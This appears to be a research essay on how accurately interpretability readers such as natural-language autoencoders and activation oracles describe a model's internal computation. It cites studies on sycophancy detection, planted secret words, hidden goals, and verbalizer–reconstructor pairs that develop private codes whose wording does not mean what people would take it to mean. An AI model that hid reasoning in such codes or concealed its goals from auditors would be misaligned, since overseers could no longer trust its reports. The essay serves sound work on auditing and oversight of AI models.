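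Šekrst and Geld give an example of a claim that is hard to verify but usually true. If someone says cilantro tastes like soap to them, listeners can't check, but they accept this because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. The same person might easily misremember which street a restaurant was on, which anyone could look up.

Trivial claims can also make the floor fail. Denamganaï notes that every activation has some true but empty accounts, such as "the model is processing text". If 250 of a reader's 300 computation claims were like this, e_U could be at most 17 percent, however badly the reader described the text. Such a reader would be useless, but it would violate the floor. Restricting the floor to informative claims would avoid this problem, if researchers could agree on which claims are informative.

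Denamganaï argues that claims about the context are the easy case. This supports using their error rate as a lower bound for claims about computation, if the two kinds of claim are alike in every other respect. But a reader could be prone to inventing quotations without being equally prone to inventing plans, and then its error rate could be lower for claims about computation.

If the floor on the error rate is set too high, an auditor may dismiss a true warning, such as "The model is hiding its real goal", because the reader keeps misquoting the text. The auditor may also act on reports about plans the model never had if the ceiling is set too low.

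### How much difference would matter?

Another option is to assume that the two error rates are similar and work out how the conclusion changes as that assumption is relaxed. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis (the term has nothing to do with a judge's sensitivity). It is convenient to compare odds, because they keep the resulting rates between 0 and 100 percent. The odds of error are the share of false claims divided by the share of true ones. Suppose that the odds for the two kinds of claim differ by at most a factor of Γ, in either direction:

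odds(e_C) / Γ ≤ odds(e_U) ≤ Γ × odds(e_C)

With an e_C of 40 percent, the odds of error are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If Γ is 3, the odds for computation claims lie between 0.22 and 2, so e_U lies between 18 and 67 percent.

| Largest factor Γ | e_U if e_C = 5% | e_U if e_C = 40% | e_U if e_C = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3 to 7% | 31 to 50% | 73 to 86% |
| 2 | 3 to 10% | 25 to 57% | 67 to 89% |
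| 3 | 2 to 14% | 18 to 67% | 57 to 92% |
| 5 | 1 to 21% | 12 to 77% | 44 to 95% |
| 10 | 1 to 34% | 6 to 87% | 29 to 98% |

An auditor can use the table to find how large Γ would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether most of a reader's computation claims are true. If e_C is 40 percent, a Γ of 1.5 is enough to bring e_U to 50 percent, so the conclusion is fragile. If e_C is 5 percent, Γ would have to be 19. If e_C is 80 percent, the computation claims could be mostly true only if their odds of error were less than a quarter of those for context claims.

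The context claims give a sense of how large Γ might be, though they can't establish the right value. In the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that Zhang and Turner quote, 36 percent of thematic claims are false, compared with 76 percent of claims about a detail. The odds of error differ by a factor of 5.6, even though both kinds of claim concern the text. Retraining can also change the odds substantially. Lek and colleagues' rerun of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA had an assertion risk of 83.7 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the released version, a factor of 2.4 in the odds. Anyone who limits Γ to 3 is therefore assuming that the odds of error change less between claims about the text and claims about computation than between thematic claims and claims about a detail. Adjusting for specificity might justify a smaller Γ, since it removes one known source of difference, but nobody knows how much difference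 would remain.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If the 40 percent comes from 400 independent claims, the 95 percent interval for e_C is 35 to 45 percent. With a Γ of 3, this widens the range for e_U from 18 to 67 percent to 15 to 71 percent. Checking every context claim would remove the sampling error, but the range would still be 18 to 67 percent.

Some researchers use expert opinion to choose such limits. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* cites earlier work that used it to narrow worst-case bounds. To set limits for readers, experts would have to know how much the odds of error usually differ between claims about text and claims about computation, which they can learn only by testing claims about computation.

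### Shared reliability

The sensitivity analysis treats all values within its limits alike, whereas a Bayesian analysis assigns them probabilities. This makes explicit what we can infer about e_U from a measured e_C. In a large hypothetical population of readers, each with its own pair of error rates, a low e_C is evidence of a low e_U only if readers that are good at describing texts also tend to be good at describing computation.

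A simple model expresses each error rate as the logarithm of its odds and assumes that the pairs follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r. Suppose both kinds of log-odds have mean m and standard deviation s. Once a researcher has measured a reader's log-odds for context claims, c, the log-odds for its computation claims have

mean m + r(c − m) and standard deviation s√(1 − r²)

Suppose m is 0, an error rate of 50 percent, and s is 1.5. Before any measurement, e_U has a 95 percent chance of lying between 5 and 95 percent. The table gives the middle estimate and 95 percent range for e_U after a measurement of e_C.

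| Correlation r | e_U after e_C = 5% | e_U after e_C = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (5 to 95%) | 50% (5 to 95%) |
| 0.5 | 19% (2 to 75%) | 81% (25 to 98%) |
| 0.9 | 7% (2 to 20%) | 93% (80 to 98%) |

With a correlation of 0.5, an excellent record on the text lowers the middle estimate a good deal but still leaves an e_U of 75 percent within the range. Even a high correlation isn't sufficient, because the model also assumes that readers are, on average, equally good at both subjects. If every reader's odds of error were ten times as high for claims about computation, the correlation would be perfect, but a reader with an e_C of 5 percent would have an e_U of 34 percent.

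We cannot estimate r by checking context claims alone, however many we check. We would need to measure both error rates for a collection of readers, and the result would apply to untested claims only if they resemble the tested ones. Human self-reports don't prove that r must be high. Šekrst and Geld imagine the speaker who dislikes cilantro adding "and that is why I left the restaurant early". Psychologists have found that people get this kind of causal claim wrong while sounding equally sure, so the same person can be reliable about the dislike but unreliable about what it made them do.

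The table is symmetrical, so in this model a high e_C counts against a reader as much as a low e_C counts in its favor. Many people would expect a high e_C to count for more. A reader that can't describe the text correctly seems unlikely to describe anything else correctly, while one that can may still have no insight into the model it is explaining.

We can test this intuition with a different model of reader faults. Suppose a reader can have any of three faults, each occurring independently. A shared fault makes both error rates high. A text-only fault might be a habit of inventing quotations, and a model-only fault might be a habit of attributing the reader's own conclusions to the target model. If 30 percent of readers have the shared fault and 50 percent have the model-only fault, the chance that e_U is high is 65 percent before anyone measures e_C. How much the measurement changes that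 chance depends on how common text-only faults are.

| | Chance of a high e_U if 40% of readers have a text-only fault | Chance of a high e_U if no reader has one |
|---|---|---|
| Before measuring e_C | 65% | 65% |
| After a high e_C | 76% | 100% |
| After a low e_C | 50% | 50% |

If text-only faults don't exist, a high e_C is stronger evidence than a low one, as intuition suggests. A high e_C then proves that the reader has the shared fault and raises the chance of a high e_U by 35 points, while a low e_C reduces it by only 15. But if 40 percent of readers have a text-only fault, a high e_C raises the chance by just 11 points, while a low e_C still reduces it by 15. A low e_C doesn't bring the chance below 50 percent in either case, because half of all readers have the model-only fault, which context claims can't reveal.

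Some evidence suggests that text-only faults occur. According to Denamganaï, Blank and colleagues found that nearly every NLA explanation they examined contained a claim that the surrounding context contradicted, but that NLAs still revealed much of the intermediate content their benchmark tested for. If this pattern is common, a high e_C is weaker evidence against the claims about computation than it appears.

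How much a measurement can change the estimate also depends on how surprising the result is. The average of the possible updated chances, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the original 65 percent, so a result that was nearly certain in advance can hardly change the estimate. Most published counts for NLAs are already high, so one more high count would change it very little.

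## Why might errors about computation differ from errors about the input?

Several aspects of how readers learn suggest that the two kinds of claim have different error rates. Most suggest that e_U is higher, but some could lower it, and the effect often depends on how unusual the target model is.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that because NLA training rewards only reconstruction, an explanation can score well and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one clause identifies an activation by the words it fires on, "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news.

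Suppose the reconstructor can rebuild the activation equally well from the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" alone. Deleting the clause about bad news then leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activation. An experimenter could tell the two clauses apart by altering the activation, since they predict different changes in the model's behavior, but the reward doesn't include this test.

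One reply is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt rewarded even ones. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanations had captured the model's belief about the reward.

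Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the reconstruction score. They argue that the edited word picks out a different activation, and that an experiment on the model was needed to show what that activation does. They are right about the score, but the experiment also gives the explanation some support, because the model's answers moved in the direction we would expect from the word "penalized". A clause that passes such a test becomes a tested computation claim, but most clauses are never tested this way.

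If the reward made context claims more accurate and ignored characterizing clauses, e_U would exceed e_C. This would break the assumption that a reader is equally reliable on both subjects once specificity and signal strength are the same. But the reward may not make context claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false context claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Zhang and Turner's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. Clauses that the reward ignored might have escaped that decline, which would leave e_U below e_C.

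Training may remove clauses that add nothing to the reconstruction. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. They say this happened because the sentence never varied and used up part of a 150-token limit. By the same reasoning, a claim about computation that persists through long training probably helps the reconstructor, unless the penalty for drifting from the warm-start style preserves it. The claim could still be false, like the invented surnames in the Jonn Hart example.

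True information can also fail to raise the reward. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly calls it horizontal rules out two of the four directions. But left and right cancel out when averaged, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected error as before. The reward therefore doesn't encourage a verbalizer to include true claims of this kind. Leaving them out raises the error rate, because the rate is the share of written claims that are false. Nobody has shown whether this affects claims about computation more than claims about the text.

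### Guesses inherited from the warm start

Claude Opus 4.5 writes the warm-start summaries from the text, without access to the target model's activations. It is prompted for the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task.

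The researchers acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit the problem, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, where Claude might have speculated about an assistant's motives.

Claude can read the passage it describes, but it has to guess at another model's thoughts. Suppose Claude wrote "the model suspects a test" for every passage that looks like a benchmark question. The verbalizer would learn to write the same words whenever an activation shows signs of a benchmark. Reinforcement learning would put little pressure on the verbalizer to drop them because, unlike the sentence about Carthage, they vary with the text and help the reconstructor. The claim would be false whenever the target model had processed the question without suspecting a test.

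An inherited guess violates the assumption that both kinds of claim report what the activation holds. e_U would then depend partly on how well Claude can guess a model's thoughts from a text. Claude might guess well for ordinary passages, but it would do worse when the model's processing departs from what the text suggests, and auditors care most about those cases.

Zhang and Turner tested how far reinforcement learning corrects a bad warm start. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B identically except for the summaries. For one, they told Claude to identify each passage's important features and then write related nonsense that was "100% false". For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

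| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction between the two NLAs, but one NLA's claims were still plausible about eleven times as often as the other's. Comparing only their final FVEs would not reveal this difference.

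Zhang and Turner suggest two possible reasons. First, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything false, and that quote may be enough for a good reconstruction. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary still reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to use.

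The experiment used a small, fairly old model and a small dataset, and it measured only claims that a judge could compare with the text. It still suggests that false computation claims in the warm-start summaries could survive training without much effect on the FVE. In an ordinary warm start, Claude's summaries probably describe the text fairly accurately, so most false context claims must arise later, when the verbalizer infers details from an activation. Computation claims can go wrong in the same way, but Claude's wrong guesses about computation in the summaries add another source of error.

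### The reader's own knowledge

A reader is a language model, so its answers may come from its own training rather than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied two older kinds of reader. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of the activation oracle, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations from a whole passage.

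Li and colleagues began with a test from earlier research. The target model processes text about a subject, such as the United States, and the reader has to name a related fact, such as the currency. On six such tasks, a LIT reader built from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 percent. The same Llama model also averaged 64 percent when it received the plain text instead of activations. With a Mistral model, the average was 68 percent from the text alone and 61 percent from the reader. A good score therefore doesn't show that a reader reveals anything about the target model beyond the text it was processing.

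To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues made up a set of people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked the readers about them. One version of the data used attributes that fit the stereotypes associated with each name, another shuffled the attributes among the people, and the last used made-up attributes. The table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes for the Llama models.

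| | Attributes fit the name | Shuffled attributes | Made-up attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |

Patchscopes has an advantage here because it produces one answer for each layer and scores a success if any of them is right. The clearest results are LIT's for country of origin, where accuracy was 72 percent when the countries fit the names and 3 percent after shuffling. The error rate for claims about what the target had learned was therefore 28 percent when the target had learned what the reader would have predicted anyway, and 97 percent when it had not.

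Missing information does not fully explain why the readers failed on made-up attributes. In a follow-up with more people and fewer possible answers, both readers still scored zero, even though a simple linear classifier found the right attribute from the activations 25 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Newer readers do better. *Activation Oracles* repeated the experiment with its own set of shuffled attributes. More varied training raised accuracy on open models from about 5 to about 14 percent, and oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These oracles must be getting some information from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong. Some of those errors may be due to the target models, whose knowledge was brittle. The target models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions.

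These results count against assuming that claims with the same recorded features, such as specificity, have the same error rate. The error rate also depends on how closely the target matches the reader's expectations. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so its guesses about ordinary behavior may often be right, which would lower e_U. These guesses are more likely to be wrong if later training has given the target an unusual goal. Unusual texts cause similar errors in context claims, but a researcher can find those errors by checking the text.

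Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less prone to making its own inferences than a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only one activation. This is plausible, since the verbalizer has less to reason from. But receiving only one activation doesn't prevent a model from answering from its own knowledge. Patchscopes also works from one activation, and it never named a made-up attribute.

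### Questions outside an oracle's training

Activation oracles are trained mostly on questions about texts, so a user who asks what the target model is planning is relying on the oracle to generalize.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* criticizes LatentQA, the set of questions about system prompts that earlier oracles trained on, for two reasons. The questions concern details of a prompt, so they don't teach an oracle about the model's reasoning. Many of the answers may also be hard to recover from the activations, in which case the training rewards guessing.

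Instead, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations. This change alone raised the score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The new questions are closer to what auditors want to know, but the answers still come from text that the target model went on to write, so the training doesn't cover reasoning that the model never writes down.

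An oracle's error rate on familiar questions may not hold for unfamiliar ones, even if the activations contain the answers equally clearly. Most people would expect the rate to rise, and *Activation Oracles* notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. But an oracle can also give the same answer to every unfamiliar question, which makes the effect on e_U less predictable.

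*Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether oracles could detect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the activation, and the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time. Yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" helped distinguish sycophantic cases from ordinary ones. Given one of each at random, it gave more weight to "Yes" on the sycophantic case 83 percent of the time.

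An oracle that always answers "No" is wrong only when the right answer is "Yes". If 20 of 1,000 responses were sycophantic, its error rate would be 2 percent, but it would miss all 20. So e_U can be low even when the oracle detects none of the cases the auditor is looking for.

### Words that work as a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so the words in their explanations can acquire nonstandard meanings. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model is hesitating" when the text is a legal contract. The reconstructor learns to associate those words with contracts and rebuilds the activation well. The false claim then gets a high reward, which makes the verbalizer more likely to repeat it.

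*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small experiments with synthetic text. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes generated from a fixed template, so Dingeto knew what was true of each one and what the target model had read when its activation was recorded. In all five runs of standard training, the explanations contained false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For the affected claims, the share that mattered to the reconstruction exceeded the share that was true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

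One code used a slot that the target model had not yet read. The verbalizer stated a value for the slot anyway, and the reconstructor relied on that value. The verbalizer could not have been reporting the slot's content, because the activation didn't contain it.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims still mattered. This suggests that the false wording carried information that only a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer could use.

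In a private code, the words in an explanation don't mean what a person would take them to mean. Whether codes raise e_U more than e_C depends on which words the pair adopts as code. Words about computation may be easier to adopt, because the warm start ties "poem" to activations from actual poems but ties "hesitating" only to Claude's guesses. That would raise e_U. But a verbalizer could just as well use invented names and quotations as its code, which would raise e_C instead. All of Dingeto's claims were about the text, and the paper explicitly excludes a model's downstream computation from its idea of faithfulness.

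Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling the snippets and translating the text into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so they concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes. This result makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the kind that Dingeto found, because a false statement such as "the model is hesitating" is still there after translation. Dingeto's models were tiny and their texts very repetitive, so it is unclear whether NLAs for large models develop such codes.

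### Claims without agreed truth conditions

It is unclear what would make a claim such as "the model believes that even numbers earn a reward" true. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state this claim refers to could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward certain outputs. All three would respond the same way if an experimenter changed "rewarded" to "penalized".

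They also describe a state that becomes active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. More testing can rule out some of these interpretations. If the state is also active for Atlanta, for example, it doesn't stand for Texas alone. But testing can't establish whether a state counts as a belief unless people first agree on what a belief is in a language model.

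e_U may not be a single number, because some claims, such as those that attribute beliefs to the model, have unclear truth conditions. Suppose a reader makes 300 claims about the model's computation, and 90 of them attribute beliefs to it. Of the other 210, 84 are false.

| Treatment of the 90 belief claims | Errors | Out of | e_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as true | 84 | 300 | 28% |
| Left out | 84 | 210 | 40% |
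| All count as false | 174 | 300 | 58% |

Researchers could avoid much of the ambiguity by counting a belief claim as correct whenever some internal state tracks the relevant difference. But an error rate measured by this loose standard would not apply to the stronger claim that the reader wrote.

### The case for similar error rates

The same network generates claims about the text and claims about the model, often in the same explanation and from the same activation, and the reward does not distinguish between them. If training leads a verbalizer to embellish, it will probably embellish in both kinds of claim. An activation that holds little clear information could also cause errors in both.

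Lek and colleagues followed three NLAs through training, using an index that combined assertion risk with the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and repetition. The index rose along with the FVE for all three target models, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The same pattern in three families of models is some evidence that the training recipe generally encourages embellishment.

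The evidence is limited because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The index also mixes false claims with bad writing, and the false claims it counts are all about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such rise in false claims for their Claude NLAs.

Both kinds of claim come from one source, but their error rates may still differ, as human psychology shows. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgments, and explain them with general beliefs about how such decisions are made. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the faces. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Šekrst and Geld,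 who compare these findings with NLAs, also report critics' objection that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person could observe. They also cite a later study in which misleading feedback influenced people more when their internal evidence was weak, so their reports were not pure invention. The comparison shows that someone can accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about why they decided as they did, but it can't supply a value for e_U because NLAs work differently from human introspection.

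Even if both kinds of claim share a cause of error, the rates can differ a lot. Suppose embellishment makes 30 percent of all claims false, whatever their subject. Of the remaining claims, 10 percent of those about the text and 50 percent of those about computation are false for other reasons. Then

e_C = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%

e_U = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%

In this example, e_U can't be below 30 percent, because embellishment alone makes that share of claims false. But a researcher who measures only the 37 percent can't tell how much of it comes from embellishment. If embellishment, the shared cause, accounted for only 5 percent and the rest came from inventing quotations, e_U could be as low as 5 percent.

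## What is found when claims about computation are tested?

Researchers can test some claims about a model's computation by setting up cases where they know the answer. They can rerun the model with part of its prompt removed, choose problems with a predictable intermediate step, plant a fact in the model, or alter its activations and watch what it does. NLAs do well on some of these tests and badly on others. But nearly all the published scores measure how often an explanation reveals a true fact, not what share of its claims are false.

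### Recall and the error rate

Recall is the share of known facts that a reader reports. The error rate for tested computation claims, e_T, is the share of those claims that are false. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 because of a hint in the prompt and 100 that it would have given even without the hint. Researchers count how often three readers write that the hint caused the answer.

| Reader | Claims it when true | Claims it when false | Recall | e_T |
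|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20% | 2 of 22, or 9% |
| Talkative | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80% | 60 of 140, or 43% |
| Silent | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% | undefined |

The talkative reader has four times the recall of the cautious one and nearly five times the error rate. An auditor who wants to miss nothing might prefer the talkative reader, but e_U measures errors only in the claims that explanations contain, so its nearest counterpart is e_T. A test that reports only recall could score the talkative reader at 80 percent without showing that almost half of its claims were wrong.

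### Whether a hint caused an answer

Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and had it answer with a single letter. In one example, the model answers B on its own but switches to D when the prompt mentions a professor who favors D, so the hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the professor favors B and the model answers B, as it would have anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the letter it recommends, so the run without the hint is needed to tell whether the hint caused the answer. The other hints were an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a grading function that revealed the answer, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access.

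A judge then had to choose whether the hint drove the answer or the model reached it on its own. Denamganaï ran this test with several judges, some of which read the NLA's explanation and some the transcript. Since a judge can sometimes guess the true account from its wording, each judge also did the test with evidence from an unrelated case. The gain is the increase in score when the judge has the right evidence instead, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a judge that scores 0.563 with unrelated evidence and 0.615 with the right evidence has a gain of 0.052 / 0.437, or 12 percent.

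There were 388 of these comparisons and similar ones for Qwen, built from 77 questions. A judge could do well without learning anything about the model, because a hint that changes the model's answer usually points to a wrong answer, while the control hint usually points to a right one. A judge that called a hint causal whenever it pointed to a wrong answer would gain 57 percent. Denamganaï therefore also scored two subsets in which every hint pointed to a wrong answer. No judge that read the explanations gained more than 8 percent on the full set or on either subset.

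The activations did contain relevant information. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, ranked a randomly chosen hint-driven case above a randomly chosen control 73 and 72 percent of the time on Qwen's two sets of questions, and 87 and 76 percent of the time for Gemma-3-12B. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Denamganaï also tested the same two NLAs on facts about the text. A language model wrote short true descriptions of real conversations, then changed one or two details to make false ones. Lek and colleagues' error rates for these NLAs allow a third comparison.

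| | NLA for Qwen2.5-7B | NLA for Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Context claims unsupported or contradicted (Lek and colleagues) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Gain in telling true from false descriptions of the text, for a language model reading the explanation | 12% | 26% |
| Gain in telling whether a hint caused the answer, for any judge reading the explanation | At most 8% | At most 8% |

The NLA with fewer false context claims was also more helpful for choosing between descriptions of the text, but not for the hints. Two NLAs are too few to establish a pattern. A language model that read the transcript instead of the explanation had a gain of nearly 100 percent on the descriptions, so choosing between them was not unreasonably hard.

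None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. As with the silent reader, the NLAs' recall was zero and e_T could not be calculated, so the last row does not show a high error rate for claims about computation.

The explanations also barely helped judges identify which type of hint the prompt contained, even though anyone could read this in the prompt. The gains were at most 2 percent for Qwen and 5 percent for Gemma. So the test doesn't show that NLAs have particular difficulty with causes. Their explanations may omit hints at the one position Denamganaï examined, just before the answer, but include them at other positions.

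For Gemma, Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle, prompted with the generic request "Describe this text." Its answers gave a gain of 19 percent on the descriptions of the text and at most 5 percent on the hints. A direct question about the hint might have produced more claims, including false ones.

Bazzani and Mossing built a similar test for Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted the mark as the cause of a wrong answer if the model chose the marked option but answered correctly once the mark was gone, and not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. Their test set had 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

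Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the judge. It read the NLA's explanation at the final square and estimated the probability that the mark had influenced the answer. It also saw 48 other explanations, each labeled with the correct verdict. These examples help the judge use subtle evidence, but they also mean an explanation can be useful without making any claim about influence. Suppose explanations tended to describe lists when the answer was influenced and exams when it wasn't. The judge could learn to use that difference even if no explanation mentioned the mark. The test therefore measures how much information the text contains, and doesn't give recall or e_T.

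Performance stopped improving after the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï found some such information with probes, at least for hints and in other models, so a cause's absence from an NLA's explanation doesn't prove that the activation lacks information about it.

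### The causes of ordinary behavior

Hints are an artificial case because the experimenter knows in advance what might have influenced the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of unexpected behavior in responses to real user prompts. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt. A language model picks out an unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which changes make the behavior disappear.

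In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, without changing what the code does, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of an interpretability tool. The tools were an NLA, an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation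 into a small number of labeled features.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight. The predictor did use the tools' output, but the cases where this helped were offset by cases where the output was misleading or lacked the relevant information.

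The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never said that one caused the other. Among the claims where the edit changed the behavior, a judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 0.6 percent. At that rate, researchers who wanted to measure e_T on 100 explicit causal statements would need about 17,000 such cases.

This is a serious negative result for anyone who hopes to use NLAs to explain behavior, but we can't estimate e_T from it either. An NLA could fail to improve predictions because its claims are false, because it leaves out the cause, or because the transcript already reveals as much as the NLA does. So Lek and colleagues' 76 percent for the context claims of the released Gemma-3-27B NLA can't be compared with another study's finding of no improvement in predictions.

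Counterfactual runs also test only part of a typical computation claim. Renaming the parameters shows that the names mattered, but not whether the model inferred a range from them, recalled a similar function or skipped the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behavior, not about internal computation. If an NLA wrote "the model trusts the professor", a run without the hint could confirm the professor's influence but not the model's trust.

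### Intermediate steps

For some questions, researchers can infer an intermediate step that a model probably computes before it answers. According to Denamganaï's description of WorkspaceBench, Blank and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B to complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is". The answer is "Fe", and the expected intermediate step is "iron". They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly more than 80 percent of the time without written reasoning, and neither the prompt nor the model's continuation named the intermediate step.

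On this benchmark, NLAs revealed much of the hidden content even though nearly every explanation made false claims about the text. This is the best evidence so far that a reader can be unreliable about the text and still informative about computation. But it doesn't show that the NLAs' claims about computation were more accurate than their claims about context, because the two were scored differently. Success was measured by recall, so an explanation that mentioned iron would count as a success even if it also mentioned copper and zinc. Failure was measured by whether an explanation contained any false claim, so a long explanation could fail even if most of its claims were true.

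The labels are also inferred. Blank and colleagues chose many of the tasks because they could work out the likely intermediate step from the prompt alone. A language model that reads only the prompt also does well at naming these steps. An NLA might therefore mention iron because its verbalizer recognized a question about element 26 and supplied the name itself. The target model might also have memorized that element 26 is Fe, without representing the word "iron" as an intermediate step. In either case, the explanation would count as correct even though its claim about the computation was false.

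This problem is harder in mathematics, where a question may have several valid solutions. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal the reasoning behind math answers that a model gives without writing any steps. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark. Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately with a number, and the NLA read the activation just before the answer. A judge saw the problem, the model's answer, the correct answer and an explanation, and decided whether the explanation described a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula".

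A plausible method may not be the one the model used. Many quadratic equations can be solved by factoring or with the quadratic formula, so an explanation that named either would look plausible even if the model had guessed. The scoring is also generous, because the NLA generates five explanations for each problem and succeeds if any of them is plausible. If each explanation independently had a 20 percent chance of being plausible, the NLA would succeed on 67 percent of problems even though 80 percent of its explanations would fail.

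Scores on this test rose early in training and then fell while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think the explanations may replace information about methods with information that is more useful for rebuilding the activation. Recall could have fallen because later explanations name wrong methods or because they name fewer methods, and only naming wrong methods would raise e_T.

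### Planted and latent facts

When researchers plant a fact in a model, they don't have to infer what the model knows. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep a secret word, with 100 prompts for each. The NLA explained the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. A judge read the explanation and made three guesses at the secret word, and the NLA passed if one was correct.

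The judge makes the three guesses, so the NLA can pass without claiming that anything is a secret. The result also depends on which activation the NLA reads. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. A low score on one layer may therefore be weak evidence about what information the model represents.

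Planted facts are probably easier to find than the causes of natural behavior. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning, the usual way to plant a fact in experiments, leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already, so it doesn't stand out.

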